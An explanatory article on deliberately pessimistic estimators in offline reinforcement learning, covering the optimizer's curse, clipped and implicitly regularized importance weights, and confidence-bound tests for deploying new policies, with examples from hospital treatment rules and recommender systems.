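# Deliberately biased estimators whose errors fall on the safe side

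## Why bias an estimate on purpose

A deliberately biased estimator is a statistical procedure designed to err in a chosen direction. People who run hospitals, online shops or robots often have to judge a new way of making decisions before anyone tries it, using records of the old way. Where those records are sparse, some of the methods they use underestimate how well the new way will do or overestimate the harm it will cause. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions to earn rewards, call this pessimism. The alternative is a neutral estimate, such as a plain average, which has no deliberate bias. The argument for pessimism starts from the fact that when someone picks the option with the highest neutral estimate, that estimate is, on average, too high.

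### A treatment rule judged from old records

Loop diuretics make the body shed salt and water, and hospitals give them to patients who are short of breath because fluid has built up in their lungs. Doctors vary a good deal in when they start and stop the drugs. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, used the records of 36,570 stays at a large academic hospital in Michigan to search for a better rule for when to give them. They sorted the patients' days into 60 states of health. The action in each state was either to give a diuretic or not to give one. A policy is a rule that fixes which action to take in each state, possibly at random. The reward is a number that scores the outcome, here 100 for a patient who left the hospital alive and −100 for one who died. The value of a policy is the average total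 reward it would earn if the hospital followed it. The doctors' own practice in 2019 had an estimated value of 87.56, which corresponds to a death rate of 6.22%.

The logged data are the recorded situations, actions and rewards. The logging policy is the one in use when the hospital collected them, here the doctors' habits, and the target policy is the new rule. Judging the target policy is hard because each record shows the result of only one action. If a patient got the drug, nobody knows how they would have done without it. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) describes the same gap in recommender systems, where the catalog may hold millions of items and the log shows only whether the user clicked the item that the system displayed. Aouali writes the value of a policy π as V(π) = E[r(X, A)]. This is the expected reward r(X, A) of an action A in a context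 X (a user, a patient), averaged over contexts and the actions π draws for them.

Lee and colleagues worked around the missing outcomes by reweighting the stays they had. A stay counts for more if the target policy would have been more likely than the doctors to take the recorded actions, and for less if it would have been less likely. For a single decision, this importance weight is the target policy's probability of the action divided by the logging policy's, and the ratios are multiplied over a whole stay. The method depends on data coverage, meaning how well the log contains the situations and actions that the target policy would produce. To measure coverage, they computed the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative as the weighted ones. It was 3,168 for the 6,805 stays of 2019. In two of the 60 states, the new rule always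 gives the diuretic, while doctors had given it about a third of the time. Among the 2,152 stays that passed through those states, the effective sample size was 550. That is about a quarter of the stays where the new rule would change treatment the most, compared with nearly half of the stays overall.

Imagine rerunning 2019 many times with fresh patients and computing the estimate afresh each time. The bias is the gap between the average of those estimates and the true value. The variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. Plain importance weighting has no bias if the analyst knows the logging probabilities and the logging policy had some chance of taking every action that the target policy might take. Its variance can be very high, though, where the logging policy seldom took an action, since a handful of records then carry enormous weights. (Clipping, which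 caps those weights, buys lower variance with some bias.)

### The optimizer's curse

If 20 options each have a true success rate of 0.5 and each is tried 10 times, every observed success rate is an unbiased estimate, because it averages 0.5 over many repeats. But the highest of the 20 observed rates averages about 0.79, and in roughly two repeats out of three, at least one option scores eight or more successes by luck. A clinic that relied on the highest observed rate would replace a treatment that works 60% of the time with one that works 50% of the time.

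Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the effect and showed that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value, and takes that estimate at face value, should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest case, three options have equal true value and normally distributed errors of standard deviation one, and the winner's estimate is 0.85 too high on average. The excess shrinks as the true values move apart, though more slowly than they first thought. According to Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, it is 0.07 when neighboring options differ by three standard deviations, but 0.54 when they differ by one, even though the analyst then picks the truly best option 73% of the time.

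That last figure fits Gelman's (2026) point in *The optimizer's curse* that the error is in the estimate, and the optimizer may be choosing perfectly well. With 20 equal options, no choice could be a mistake, and the harm comes when someone later relies on the estimate.

A learned policy is chosen from a much larger set of options, because training compares a vast number of possible rules. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, point out that an evaluation can be unbiased for any single policy and still be optimistic for the policy an optimizer chose by maximizing that evaluation. The usual remedy is sample splitting, which means choosing the policy on one part of the data and evaluating it on the rest. Lee and colleagues did this when they trained on data from 2015–2018 and tested on data from 2019. In the 20-option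 example, ten fresh trials of the winner would average 0.5 again.

Splitting the data removes errors due to luck, but not errors that a model makes in the same way on both halves. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) constructs an example. In one version, an outcome climbs steadily with a treatment's dose, reaches 1 at nine tenths of the maximum dose, and then drops to 0 at the full dose. A straight line through the origin fits the data well over the whole range, with a mean squared error of about 0.03. The line predicts the best outcome, 0.95, at the full dose, where the true outcome is 0. Choosing the dose with the highest prediction therefore selects the small region where the model greatly overestimates the outcome, and a second line fitted to fresh data has the same flaw.

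In a more realistic test, the same paper simulates refugee resettlement across 43 locations in the United States, set up so that no way of assigning people to places raises expected employment. Evaluations that filled in the missing outcomes with a fitted model still showed gains of around 60%. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported an improvement from a data-driven policy, 53 relied on a fitted model in this way. Importance weighting on held-out data avoids the bias, but its estimates were volatile with 43 locations. An analyst with little data may therefore have to choose between a stable but inflated estimate and an unbiased one that is mostly noise, and pessimism is one response to this problem.

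### A lower bound with a stated error rate

Instead of the average itself, an analyst can report a number some distance below it and let the amount of data set the distance. Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, supplied a standard tool for this, a limit on how often a sum of independent, bounded quantities exceeds its expected value by a given amount. In the form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, the probability that the sum of n rewards between 0 and 1 exceeds its expectation by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/n). Write t = nε, so that ε is the excess in the average, and the limit becomes exp(−2nε²). Set that equal to δ and solve for ε, and the lower confidence bound follows:

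L = m − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Here m is the observed average reward, n is the number of independent trials, and δ is the error probability the analyst will accept. L exceeds the true average in at most a fraction δ of repeated datasets. With δ = 0.05, L is below m by 0.39 for 10 trials, 0.12 for 100 and 0.04 for 1,000. Eight successes in ten trials therefore give a bound of 0.41.

The margin depends on n, so it can change which option is chosen. Suppose a twenty-first option, with a true success rate of 0.6 and 1,000 trials, is added to the 20. Choosing by the plain average misses this better option about 98 times in 100, because at least one of the options with ten trials nearly always succeeds on seven or more. Choosing by the lower bound misses it only about 2 times in 100, when one of the others succeeds on all ten trials. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and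 Wang, 2020) calls this problem spurious correlation, in which an inferior option that the data barely cover looks good by chance and misleads the learned policy. Here the deliberate bias improves the decision as well as the estimate, because the options have unequal numbers of trials. If they all had ten, the same margin would be subtracted from every average and the ranking would not change.

The bound holds only for an option that the analyst chose before seeing the data. If the analyst applies it with δ = 0.05 to the winner among the original 20, it lies above the true rate of 0.5 in about 19% of repeats, because the luckiest option scores nine or ten that often. One repair is to divide δ by the number of options, so that all 20 bounds hold together with probability at least 0.95. With ten trials, this increases the margin substantially, from 0.39 to 0.55.

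### What "conservative" can mean

People call an estimate conservative or pessimistic on three different grounds, and often run them together.

An estimator may be low on average, meaning that its mean over repeated datasets is below the true value, and still overestimate often. For example, an estimate that is 0.1 too high four times in five and 0.5 too low the fifth time is 0.02 too low on average. Being low on average also doesn't prevent overestimation when we select the option with the highest estimate. In the 20-option example, subtracting 0.1 from every estimated rate still leaves the winner at 0.69, when its true rate is 0.5.

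An estimate may be designed to fall below the true value with a stated probability, as Hoeffding's lower bound is. Of the three, only this is a confidence statement. Its δ limits how often the estimate is too high, but it does not limit how far off the estimate is when that happens. A critic can examine its assumptions, which are that the trials are independent, that the rewards stay within known limits, and that nobody used the same data to pick the option.

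The training procedure may instead only subtract a penalty from the value of poorly covered actions, so that the learned policy avoids them. Lee and colleagues trained their diuretic policy with such a penalty and tuned its settings by how well the resulting policies scored on validation data. A penalty tuned this way doesn't correspond to any particular error probability. Their confidence statement came from a separate step on the 2019 stays, which estimated an improvement in value of 1.03, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 2.10. The lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is a lower bound with δ = 0.025, and here it is just below zero. Their one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.03, so the policy would pass if δ were set at 0.05 but not at 0.025.

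*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a study of steroid dosing, has the same two steps. It trained its policy with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions the data do not support. A separate evaluation on one of its two databases then estimated the policy's value at 1.94 (95% interval 1.91 to 1.96), compared with 1.84 (1.82 to 1.87) for the clinicians. Any confidence in those narrow intervals has to come from the evaluation, because the pessimism in the training does not make them more reliable. The evaluation relies on a fitted model, so both intervals could fail to account for an error like the one in the dose example.

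### Which side is safe, and how far to lean

It is usually safer to underestimate a benefit and to overestimate a harm. In *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) fitted a small decision tree that assigns patients in septic shock to one of three drug strategies. The tree's estimated mortality was 27.87% when they scored it on the same patients they had used to fit it. Cross-fitting, which scores each patient with a tree fitted to other patients, raised the estimate to 37.89%. The selection effect had lowered the estimated harm by about ten percentage points, so a cautious correction has to raise it.

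The decision matters as much as the quantity. When a hospital weighs a new policy against its present one, underestimating the present one makes the newcomer look better, and the number that ought to err low is the difference between them. If the question is whether to withdraw a drug, underestimating the drug's benefit is the dangerous mistake. An estimator that someone designed to be cautious for one decision can be reckless when a colleague borrows it for another. (An analyst can also keep the estimate neutral and put the asymmetry into the losses attached to each kind of error.)

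A lower bound has to be informative as well as valid, which means it must be close enough to the true value to tell good policies from bad. An estimator that ignores the data and always returns zero satisfies any δ, because it never overestimates a non-negative reward, and it is biased low whenever the true value is positive. But it is useless because it gives every policy the same score, so it would block excellent policies along with terrible ones.

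Hoeffding's bound can fail in this way. After a single trial, with δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.22, so even a success yields a bound of −0.22, which is worse than answering zero. The margin shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trials, so reaching 0.1 takes about 150 trials and reaching 0.01 takes about 15,000. Logged data make this harder, because a log with millions of records may hold very few that bear on what the target policy would do. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of guarantees that hold with a stated probability, Steier (2025) warns that poor coverage can make such a guarantee vacuous even when the problem is otherwise simple. In that situation, Steier advises reporting an interval for the policy's value and holding off deployment until more data come in.

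## The case for clipped importance weights

Analysts clip importance weights mainly to reduce the estimate's variance. When rewards are never negative, clipping is also pessimistic, because capping the weights lowers the estimate on average. Whether this bias is cautious depends on how the analyst codes the outcome.

### Right on average, unstable in any one log

Write μ(a|x) and π(a|x) for the probabilities that the logging policy and the target policy take action a in context x, so that the importance weight is w = π(a|x) / μ(a|x). With n records, the estimated value of the target policy is

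V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ rᵢ

To see that this has no bias, fix a context and average one term over the actions that the logging policy might take. Action a comes up with probability μ(a|x) and then contributes its weight times its expected reward r(x,a), so μ(a|x) cancels:

Σₐ μ(a|x) · [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] · r(x,a) = Σₐ π(a|x) · r(x,a)

The right-hand side is the expected reward under the target policy. For this cancellation, the analyst needs the true logging probabilities, and none of them may be zero where π(a|x) is positive.

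Suppose a logging policy takes a risky action 1% of the time and a safe action otherwise, while the target policy always takes the risky one. The risky action succeeds with probability 0.8 and does harm with probability 0.2. Every risky record then has a weight of 100 and every safe record a weight of zero. In a log of 100 records, each risky success adds 100/100 = 1 to the estimate, so the estimate is always a whole number. It is 0 in about 45% of such logs, 1 in 36%, and 2 or more in 19%. The average over all logs is exactly 0.8, but a success rate of 2 or more is impossible, and an estimate of 0 would mean rejecting a policy that usually works. The standard deviation is 0.89, and reducing it to 0.09 takes 10,000 records.

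Unequal weights also make the optimizer's curse worse. Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023) warn in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* that actions the logging policy rarely took can falsely appear to earn huge rewards.

### The sign of the clipping bias

Clipping replaces every weight above a limit c by c itself:

V̂_c(π) = (1/n) Σ min(wᵢ, c) · rᵢ

Alizadeh, Bhargava and colleagues (2023) note in *Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization* that the estimate is unbiased when there is no limit on the importance weights, and zero for every policy when the limit is zero.

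Lichtenberg, Buchholz and colleagues (2023), in *Double Clipping*, derive the bias in between. Clipping changes a record only if w > c, and then it changes the weight by c − w. The bias is therefore the average, over logged actions, of (c − w) · r wherever w exceeds c. Since c − w = w · (c/w − 1), the factor w converts the average over logged actions into an average over the target policy's actions, by the same cancellation as before:

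bias = E_π[ 1{w > c} · (c/w − 1) · r(x,a) ]

The indicator 1{w > c} is one for clipped records and zero for the rest. For clipped records, c/w is below one, so the middle factor is negative. If expected rewards are never negative, neither the product nor its average is ever positive. The bias is zero only if no weight exceeds the limit or all clipped actions have an expected reward of zero.

With a limit of 10, the bias in the example is (10/100 − 1) × 0.8 = −0.72, so the estimate averages 0.08 when the true value is 0.8. But with 100 records, clipping reduces the standard deviation from 0.89 to 0.089 and the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias, from 0.79 to 0.53. Beyond about 150 records, the unclipped estimate has the smaller mean squared error, because more data reduce the variance but not the bias.

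The proof shows only that the estimate is low on average, so the estimate from a single log can still be too high. With a limit of 50, the estimate averages 0.4, half the true value of 0.8. But each risky success adds 0.5, so the 19% of logs with two or more successes give an estimate of at least 1.0.

Clipping lowers the estimate very little when the policy being evaluated resembles the logging policy, and much more when the two differ widely. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) includes a lemma that bounds the bias by the variance of the importance weights divided by c − 1, where c is the clipping limit. With a limit of 10 and a variance of 0.5, the bias is at most 0.06. In the example, the variance is 99 and the bound is 11, which is uninformative because the bias cannot exceed one.

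### The same clip applied to a cost

Suppose the same log measures harm instead of success, with a cost of 1 when the action did harm and 0 otherwise. The target policy's true harm rate is 0.2. The logging policy takes the risky action and does harm with it in 0.2% of records. Clipping reduces the weight of each of those records from 100 to 10, so the clipped estimate averages 0.02. The bias formula gives (10/100 − 1) × 0.2 = −0.18. The estimate is again too low on average, but here that is the dangerous direction because it understates harm.

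If the safe action does harm 5% of the time, the logging policy's harm rate is 5.15%. Clipping doesn't change the estimate of that rate, because the weights of a policy against itself are all one. An analyst who compares the new policy's estimated 2% with the logging policy's 5% would switch to a policy that does harm about four times as often. If the analyst had coded successes instead of harms, the estimates would be 8% and 95%, and the analyst would keep the logging policy.

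The success rate and the harm rate should add up to 1, but the two clipped estimates add up to 0.1. Clipping has removed nine tenths of the total weight, and the formula in effect assigns the missing part an outcome of zero, which means a failure in the reward coding and a harmless result in the cost coding. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) makes the choice of outcome explicit. Its method estimates the whole distribution of rewards, as the probability that the reward is at most t. For contexts the log does not cover, it sets that probability to 1 for every t, which amounts to assuming the worst possible reward.

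Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, found that policy training fails when all costs are zero or more. A policy that never takes any logged action has weights of zero throughout, so its estimated cost is zero with no variance, and no other policy can beat it. They fix this by subtracting the largest possible cost from every cost and dividing by the range, so that the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores −1. In the example, harm then scores 0 and no harm scores −1. The clipped estimate averages −0.08, which corresponds to a harm rate of 92%, far too high but wrong in the cautious direction.

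Clipping can also err on the unsafe side when zero is in the middle of the scale. The diuretic study scored survival as 100 and death as −100, so clipping the weights would pull estimates towards zero, which corresponds to a death rate of 50%. The estimates would be too low for treatments that most patients survive, but too high for treatments under which most patients die.

### Counterfactual risk minimization

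Clipping limits how much a single record can count, but estimates for different policies still differ greatly in reliability. Swaminathan and Joachims compare a policy close to the logging policy, which has a low-variance estimate, with one that favors actions the log barely covers. Their method, counterfactual risk minimization, penalizes the second for its uncertainty. ("Risk" here is the expected loss.) With losses between −1 and 0, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the chosen class satisfies

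R(π) ≤ R̂_c(π) + √(18 · Var(π) · Q / n) + 15 · c · Q / (n − 1)

R(π) is the true risk, R̂_c(π) is its clipped estimate, and Var(π) is the sample variance of the clipped, weighted losses. Q grows with the logarithm of 1/δ and with the complexity of the policy class. The bound holds for all policies at once, so it still holds for the one an optimizer picks.

The proof depends on the one-sided bias. A standard inequality relates the observed clipped average to its expectation. That expectation is at least as high as the true risk, because clipping the weights on negative losses can only raise the weighted losses. If the losses were zero or more, this step would fail and the bound would not hold.

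In practice, Swaminathan and Joachims minimize a simpler quantity, R̂_c(π) + λ √(Var(π)/n), and propose choosing both λ and c by performance on validation data. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) describes this objective as motivated by the bound, with λ as a free parameter. Like the tuned penalty in the diuretic study, a λ chosen this way has no associated error probability.

Alizadeh and colleagues explain why such a penalty helps when it is large enough to cover every policy's estimation error. If an analyst chooses the policy with the highest plain estimate, the loss relative to the best policy can be as large as the errors for the best policy and the chosen one combined, so one wildly overestimated policy is enough to ruin the result. If the analyst subtracts the penalty from each estimate before choosing, the loss is at most twice the best policy's penalty, however poor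 the estimates for other policies are. Alizadeh and colleagues expect no gain when the logging policy picks actions uniformly at random, because all the penalties are then about the same.

The penalty can also be too large. Gabbianelli and colleagues warn that in extreme cases it favors policies with no observed reward over policies with a positive but uncertain estimate. Suppose the risky action appears once in a log of 100 records and succeeds. With a limit of 10, the estimate and its standard error are both 0.1, so subtracting two standard errors leaves −0.1. A policy built on an action that failed every time the logging policy tried it has an estimate and standard error of 0, so it scores 0 and ranks higher. A policy whose actions never appear in the log would also score 0.

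### Implicit exploration and the two tails

Gabbianelli and colleagues show that a small change to the weights can make the separate penalty unnecessary. They study the implicit-exploration estimator, which adds a constant γ to the logging probability:

Ṽ(π) = (1/n) Σ [ π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / (μ(aᵢ|xᵢ) + γ) ] · rᵢ

With γ = 0.09, the weight of the risky action is 1/(0.01 + 0.09) = 10, as it was under clipping. The difference is that γ shrinks every weight a little. For an action that the logging policy takes half the time and the target policy always takes, the weight falls from 2 to about 1.7, while a limit of 10 leaves it at 2. The bias is exactly −γ · C(π), where

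C(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a|x) / (μ(a|x) + γ) · r(x,a) ]

C(π) measures how poorly the log covers the actions that produce the policy's reward. In the example, C(π) is 0.8/0.1 = 8, and the bias is −0.72, as before.

Their main result concerns regret, the value of some comparison policy π* minus the value of the policy that the method selects. For a finite class of N policies and rewards between 0 and 1, choosing the policy with the highest Ṽ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

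regret ≤ ln(2N/δ) / (γn) + 2γ · C(π*)

A larger γ shrinks the first term and increases the second. Setting γ = √(ln(2N/δ)/n) turns the bound into (2C(π*) + 1) · √(ln(2N/δ)/n). With 1,000 policies, 100,000 records and δ = 0.05, γ is about 0.01. Suppose the best policy always takes an action that succeeds 80% of the time. If the logging policy took that action in 30% of cases, the bound on regret is 0.06. If it did so in 1% of cases, the bound is 0.82, which is more than the best policy's value of 0.8.

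The proof treats overestimates and underestimates separately. With non-negative rewards, every term in the average is zero or more. A rare record with a huge weight can throw the estimate far above the truth, but no record can pull it below zero. The constant γ keeps the huge weights in check, and as a result, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, no policy's estimate exceeds its true value by more than

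h = ln(2N/δ) / (2γn)

Underestimates can be larger, up to h + 2γ · C(π), and so depend on coverage. Write π̂ for the policy with the highest estimate. The regret bound then takes one line:

V(π̂) ≥ Ṽ(π̂) − h ≥ Ṽ(π*) − h ≥ V(π*) − 2h − 2γ · C(π*)

The first step uses the limit on overestimates, the second holds because π̂ has the highest estimate, and the third uses the limit on underestimates for π* alone. The method needs no separate penalty because h is the same for every policy, so subtracting it would not change which one comes first. For a single policy fixed in advance, subtracting ln(1/δ)/(2γn) from the estimate also gives a lower confidence bound, which a deployment test can use.

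Earlier analyses used symmetric inequalities, which allow the same margin of error above and below. Nearly all had to assume that the logging policy gives every action at least some minimum probability in every context. If even one action had probability zero in one context, the guarantee was vacuous. Gabbianelli and colleagues drop that assumption.

The experiments used a dataset for recognizing 26 letters, converted into a log in which each record shows the reward for only one guessed letter. Implicit exploration worked well for a broad range of γ when the logging policy was reasonably good, and clipping behaved almost identically. A rival method that explicitly penalized the ratio π/μ was fragile, because some logging probabilities were as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and dividing by them made even a tiny penalty coefficient enormous. When the logging policies were made deliberately bad, however, implicit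 exploration did worse as γ grew, because more pessimism kept the learned policy closer to the logging policy.

### Bounds for infinite families of policies

A bound that depends on the number of policies N is useless when policies have continuous parameters, because N is then infinite. PAC-Bayesian bounds replace the count with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far the learned distribution Q over policies has moved from a distribution P that the analyst fixes before seeing the data. P can be centered on the logging policy, for example. In the version by Gabbianelli and colleagues, KL(Q*‖P) + ln(1/δ) replaces ln(2N/δ) in the regret bound, where Q* is the comparison distribution.

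Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024), in *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning*, prove one bound that covers clipping, implicit exploration and several other ways of shrinking weights. The bound limits the error in both directions and has an explicit term for the bias. For methods that only shrink weights, that term is one minus the average remaining weight. In the running example it is 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.9, the nine tenths of the weight that clipping removes. An analyst can compute this term from the logged contexts and the two policies' probabilities, without the rewards, so it is an easy way to check how much of a clipped estimate comes from data.

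The common bound also let Aouali and colleagues compare the weighting schemes on equal terms. Earlier studies had not done this because each scheme came with its own penalty. On two image-classification datasets converted into logs, clipping, implicit exploration and exponential smoothing (which raises the logging probability to a power below one) performed about equally well when training minimized the bound. Aouali and colleagues now think the large gains an earlier study reported for exponential smoothing may have come from the penalty used with it. So there is little reason to prefer a newer scheme to plain clipping on performance alone, at least on benchmarks of this size. With very large catalogs, the choice of estimator may matter even less. Aouali argues that the main obstacle there is the difficulty of optimizing objectives built on these estimators, and reports that simpler likelihood-based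 objectives consistently did better on datasets with up to a million actions.

### Choosing the limit

The limit determines how pessimistic the estimate is, but most rules for setting it are designed for accuracy. In one experiment, Aouali and colleagues followed a published suggestion and raised every logging probability below n^(−1/4) to that floor. With 10,000 records, the floor is 0.1, which gives the risky action a weight of 10. The clipped estimate is then too low by 0.72, while the unclipped estimate would have a standard deviation of only 0.09. Swaminathan and Joachims suggest starting with the ratio of the largest to the smallest logged probability, which is 99 in the example and clips almost nothing.

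Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2020), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, derive clipping from a worst-case bound on mean squared error. They replace each weight w with the v between 0 and w that minimizes 2λ(w − v) + v², where the first term stands for bias and the second for variance. The solution is min(λ, w), which is the clipped weight. They call this "pessimistic shrinkage", but the pessimism concerns the quality of a reward model. Their doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction of the reward and corrects it using the weighted records. These corrections can be positive or negative, so clipping them can bias the estimate either way.

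The same is true of the rule in *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026). For each candidate policy, the rule sets the limit that minimizes an estimated bound on the mean squared error. The bound adds the squared share of records beyond the limit to a variance term for the records within it. Earlier methods tuned the limit by trial, but with a formula one can search over policies and limits together. For the running example, the rule keeps the weights of 100 once the log has more than about 200 records.

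Beyond the limit, Liu and colleagues' estimator drops the correction and relies on the reward model alone. Suppose a model fitted mostly to records of the safe action predicts a success rate of 0.95 for the risky action too. With a small log, the estimate would then be 0.95 for a policy whose true value is 0.8. Liu and colleagues report higher expected profit than with competing methods in a problem of targeting insurance products, where the sign of the error hardly matters. A method that clips does not necessarily give a cautious estimate.

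### Removing the bias instead

Because the direction of the bias from clipping is known, Lichtenberg and colleagues try to cancel it. Their method, double clipping, raises very small weights and lowers large ones so that every weight lies between 1/L and U. The upper limit biases the estimate downwards, and the lower limit biases it upwards. In a simulation with eight actions and 300 records, repeated 100 times, double clipping gave a lower mean squared error than single clipping. They set U = L for simplicity and say they have no method for choosing U and L.

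The upward error that double clipping adds may be too small or too large to offset the downward error, because the two come from different records. With both limits at 10, each safe record in the running example gets a weight of 0.1 instead of zero. If the safe action succeeds 95% of the time, this adds about 0.09, and the estimate for the risky policy rises from 0.08 to 0.17, still far below 0.8. If the risky action instead succeeds only 5% of the time, single clipping gives 0.005 on average. Double clipping gives 0.10, twice the true value, because it includes reward from the safe action, which the target policy never takes. Double clipping therefore gives up the guarantee that the estimate is low on average, though a smaller typical error may well justify this for ranking recommendations.

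Self-normalization, another alternative, divides the weighted sum by the total weight instead of the number of records. In the example it returns the observed success rate of the risky action, which is right on average whenever the log has at least one risky record. The estimated success and harm rates also add up to 1, so it no longer matters whether the analyst codes success or harm. In general the method has some bias in small samples, which can go in either direction and vanishes as the data grow. About 37% of logs with 100 records contain no risky action, and for those the method gives no estimate.

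### Evidence from live systems

All the comparisons so far used simulations or recorded data. In *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) tested a pessimistic method on real users at ShareChat, a social media company whose recommender scores each item by a weighted mix of predicted behaviors such as clicks and shares. The action was the set of mixing weights, and the reward was a measure of long-term success such as growth or retention. They chose the policy that maximized a lower bound on that reward.

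They considered clipping, but judged that the usual way of accounting for its bias suits evaluation better than learning. Instead they computed a lower bound from the importance-weighted estimate and its variance. The standard bound relies on a normal approximation, and in their simulations it failed too often in small samples. They therefore reduce the sample size in the variance formula from N to 1 + N(E − 1)/E, where E is the effective sample size. The adjustment is slight unless coverage is very poor. With 10,000 records, it halves the sample size when E is 2 but reduces it by only 1% when E is 100. Even so, it cut the number of records needed for reliable intervals by a factor of up to 60 on synthetic data.

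In online experiments on two platforms, each with more than 160 million monthly users, the learned policies significantly outperformed the existing alternatives on several key metrics. This is good evidence that a pessimistic objective built on importance weights can work at full scale. It is weaker evidence for clipping, because the method doesn't use it. The experiments also don't separate the effect of pessimism from the effects of the other changes, including a more sensitive reward signal and a redesigned data-collection policy.

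## The case for a lower confidence bound as a deployment test

A clipped estimate can still be too high in any one log, so someone deciding whether to switch policies needs a limit on how often that happens. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) propose a rule that provides this limit. A new policy is run only if a lower confidence bound on its value is higher than the value of the baseline policy, the one already in place, and otherwise the baseline stays.

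The user sets the required value ρ and an error probability δ. The probability that the rule approves a policy whose true value is below ρ, called a false pass, is then at most δ. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) has a stricter aim for marketing systems, never to deploy a policy that earns less from customers over their lifetimes than the previous one did. A test based on finite, noisy data could achieve that only by approving nothing.

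### From log to decision

The log consists of episodes, each a complete run of decisions such as one hospital stay. Thomas and colleagues put a fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set. They use the training set to choose one candidate, the policy with the highest estimated value among those they expect to pass the test. They predict whether a policy will pass by computing its lower bound from the training episodes, using the test set's size in place of the training set's. If no policy seems likely to pass, they choose the one with the highest predicted bound. They then compute the candidate's actual bound on the test set. The algorithm returns the candidate if this bound is at least ρ. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found" and the baseline policy stays in place.

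The guarantee comes entirely from the last step. Because the analyst settles on the candidate before touching the test set, the limit on false passes holds however they chose it. The candidate can therefore come from a training method with a tuned penalty, like the one behind the diuretic policy. A poor candidate only makes "no solution found" more likely. When data are scarce, the search often finds a policy that looks excellent on the training set but fails the test. Thomas and colleagues address this by searching only among mixtures of the baseline and a new policy. If the baseline takes an action 40% of the time, an equal mixture must take it between 20% and 70% of the time.

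In their experiments, ρ was an estimate of the baseline's value that the test treated as exact. If that estimate is too low, inferior policies can get through. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, close this gap by also computing an upper bound on the baseline's value and approving a candidate only if its lower bound is at least as high. They also extend the test from reward to any harm that a user can measure. The user supplies a function g that is positive when a policy behaves unacceptably. The designer must then build an algorithm a that, given random data D, satisfies

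Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The probability refers to what the algorithm would return over many datasets, since any particular policy either meets the constraint or doesn't.

### Three ways to compute the bound

The weighted return of an episode is its total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, times its importance weight, which can be enormous when the episode has many decisions. This is a problem for Hoeffding's lower bound, whose margin is proportional to the largest possible weighted return. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) demonstrates this on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. In 100,000 episodes of up to 20 steps, the average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was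 about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. Hoeffding's lower bound was −5,831,000, even though the value being estimated can't be negative.

Their solution is to clip the weighted returns themselves at a limit c. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the mean of Y = min(X, c) is also a lower bound on the policy's value. They then apply an empirical Bernstein bound, which relies mostly on the observed standard deviation s of the clipped returns:

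L = Ȳ − s · √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The method uses a twentieth of the data to choose the clipping limit c and the rest to compute the lower bound L. In Mountain Car, a limit of about 100 gave a bound of 0.154, while the same inequality without clipping gave −129,703. The bound requires independent episodes, non-negative returns and known logging probabilities, but it doesn't assume anything about the shape of the distribution. Gaps in data coverage don't invalidate it, because any reward that can't be determined from the log counts as zero.

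Student's t-test gives a simpler bound,

L = X̄ − t · s / √n

where s is now the standard deviation of the unclipped returns and t is about 1.65 for large samples and δ = 0.05. It assumes that the average return is normally distributed, which is roughly true with enough episodes but can be far off when a few huge returns dominate.

The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average from the data. Thomas and colleagues draw 2,000 new samples from the observed returns, with replacement, and sort the 2,000 averages. The simplest lower bound is the 5th percentile of these averages. They use a corrected version that takes the percentile Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

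z = z₀ + (z₀ − u) / (1 − a(z₀ − u))

Here u is 1.645 for δ = 0.05, z₀ depends on the share of resampled averages that fall below the observed one, and a measures skewness. If z₀ and a are both zero, the formula returns the 5th percentile. The method assumes that the observed returns resemble the true distribution, including its rare large values.

The choice of bound can decide whether a new policy passes the test. Suppose 1,000 test episodes have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and none exceeds a limit of 10. The Bernstein bound is then 0.33 and the t bound is 0.45. If the baseline's value is 0.4, the new policy passes only with the t bound.

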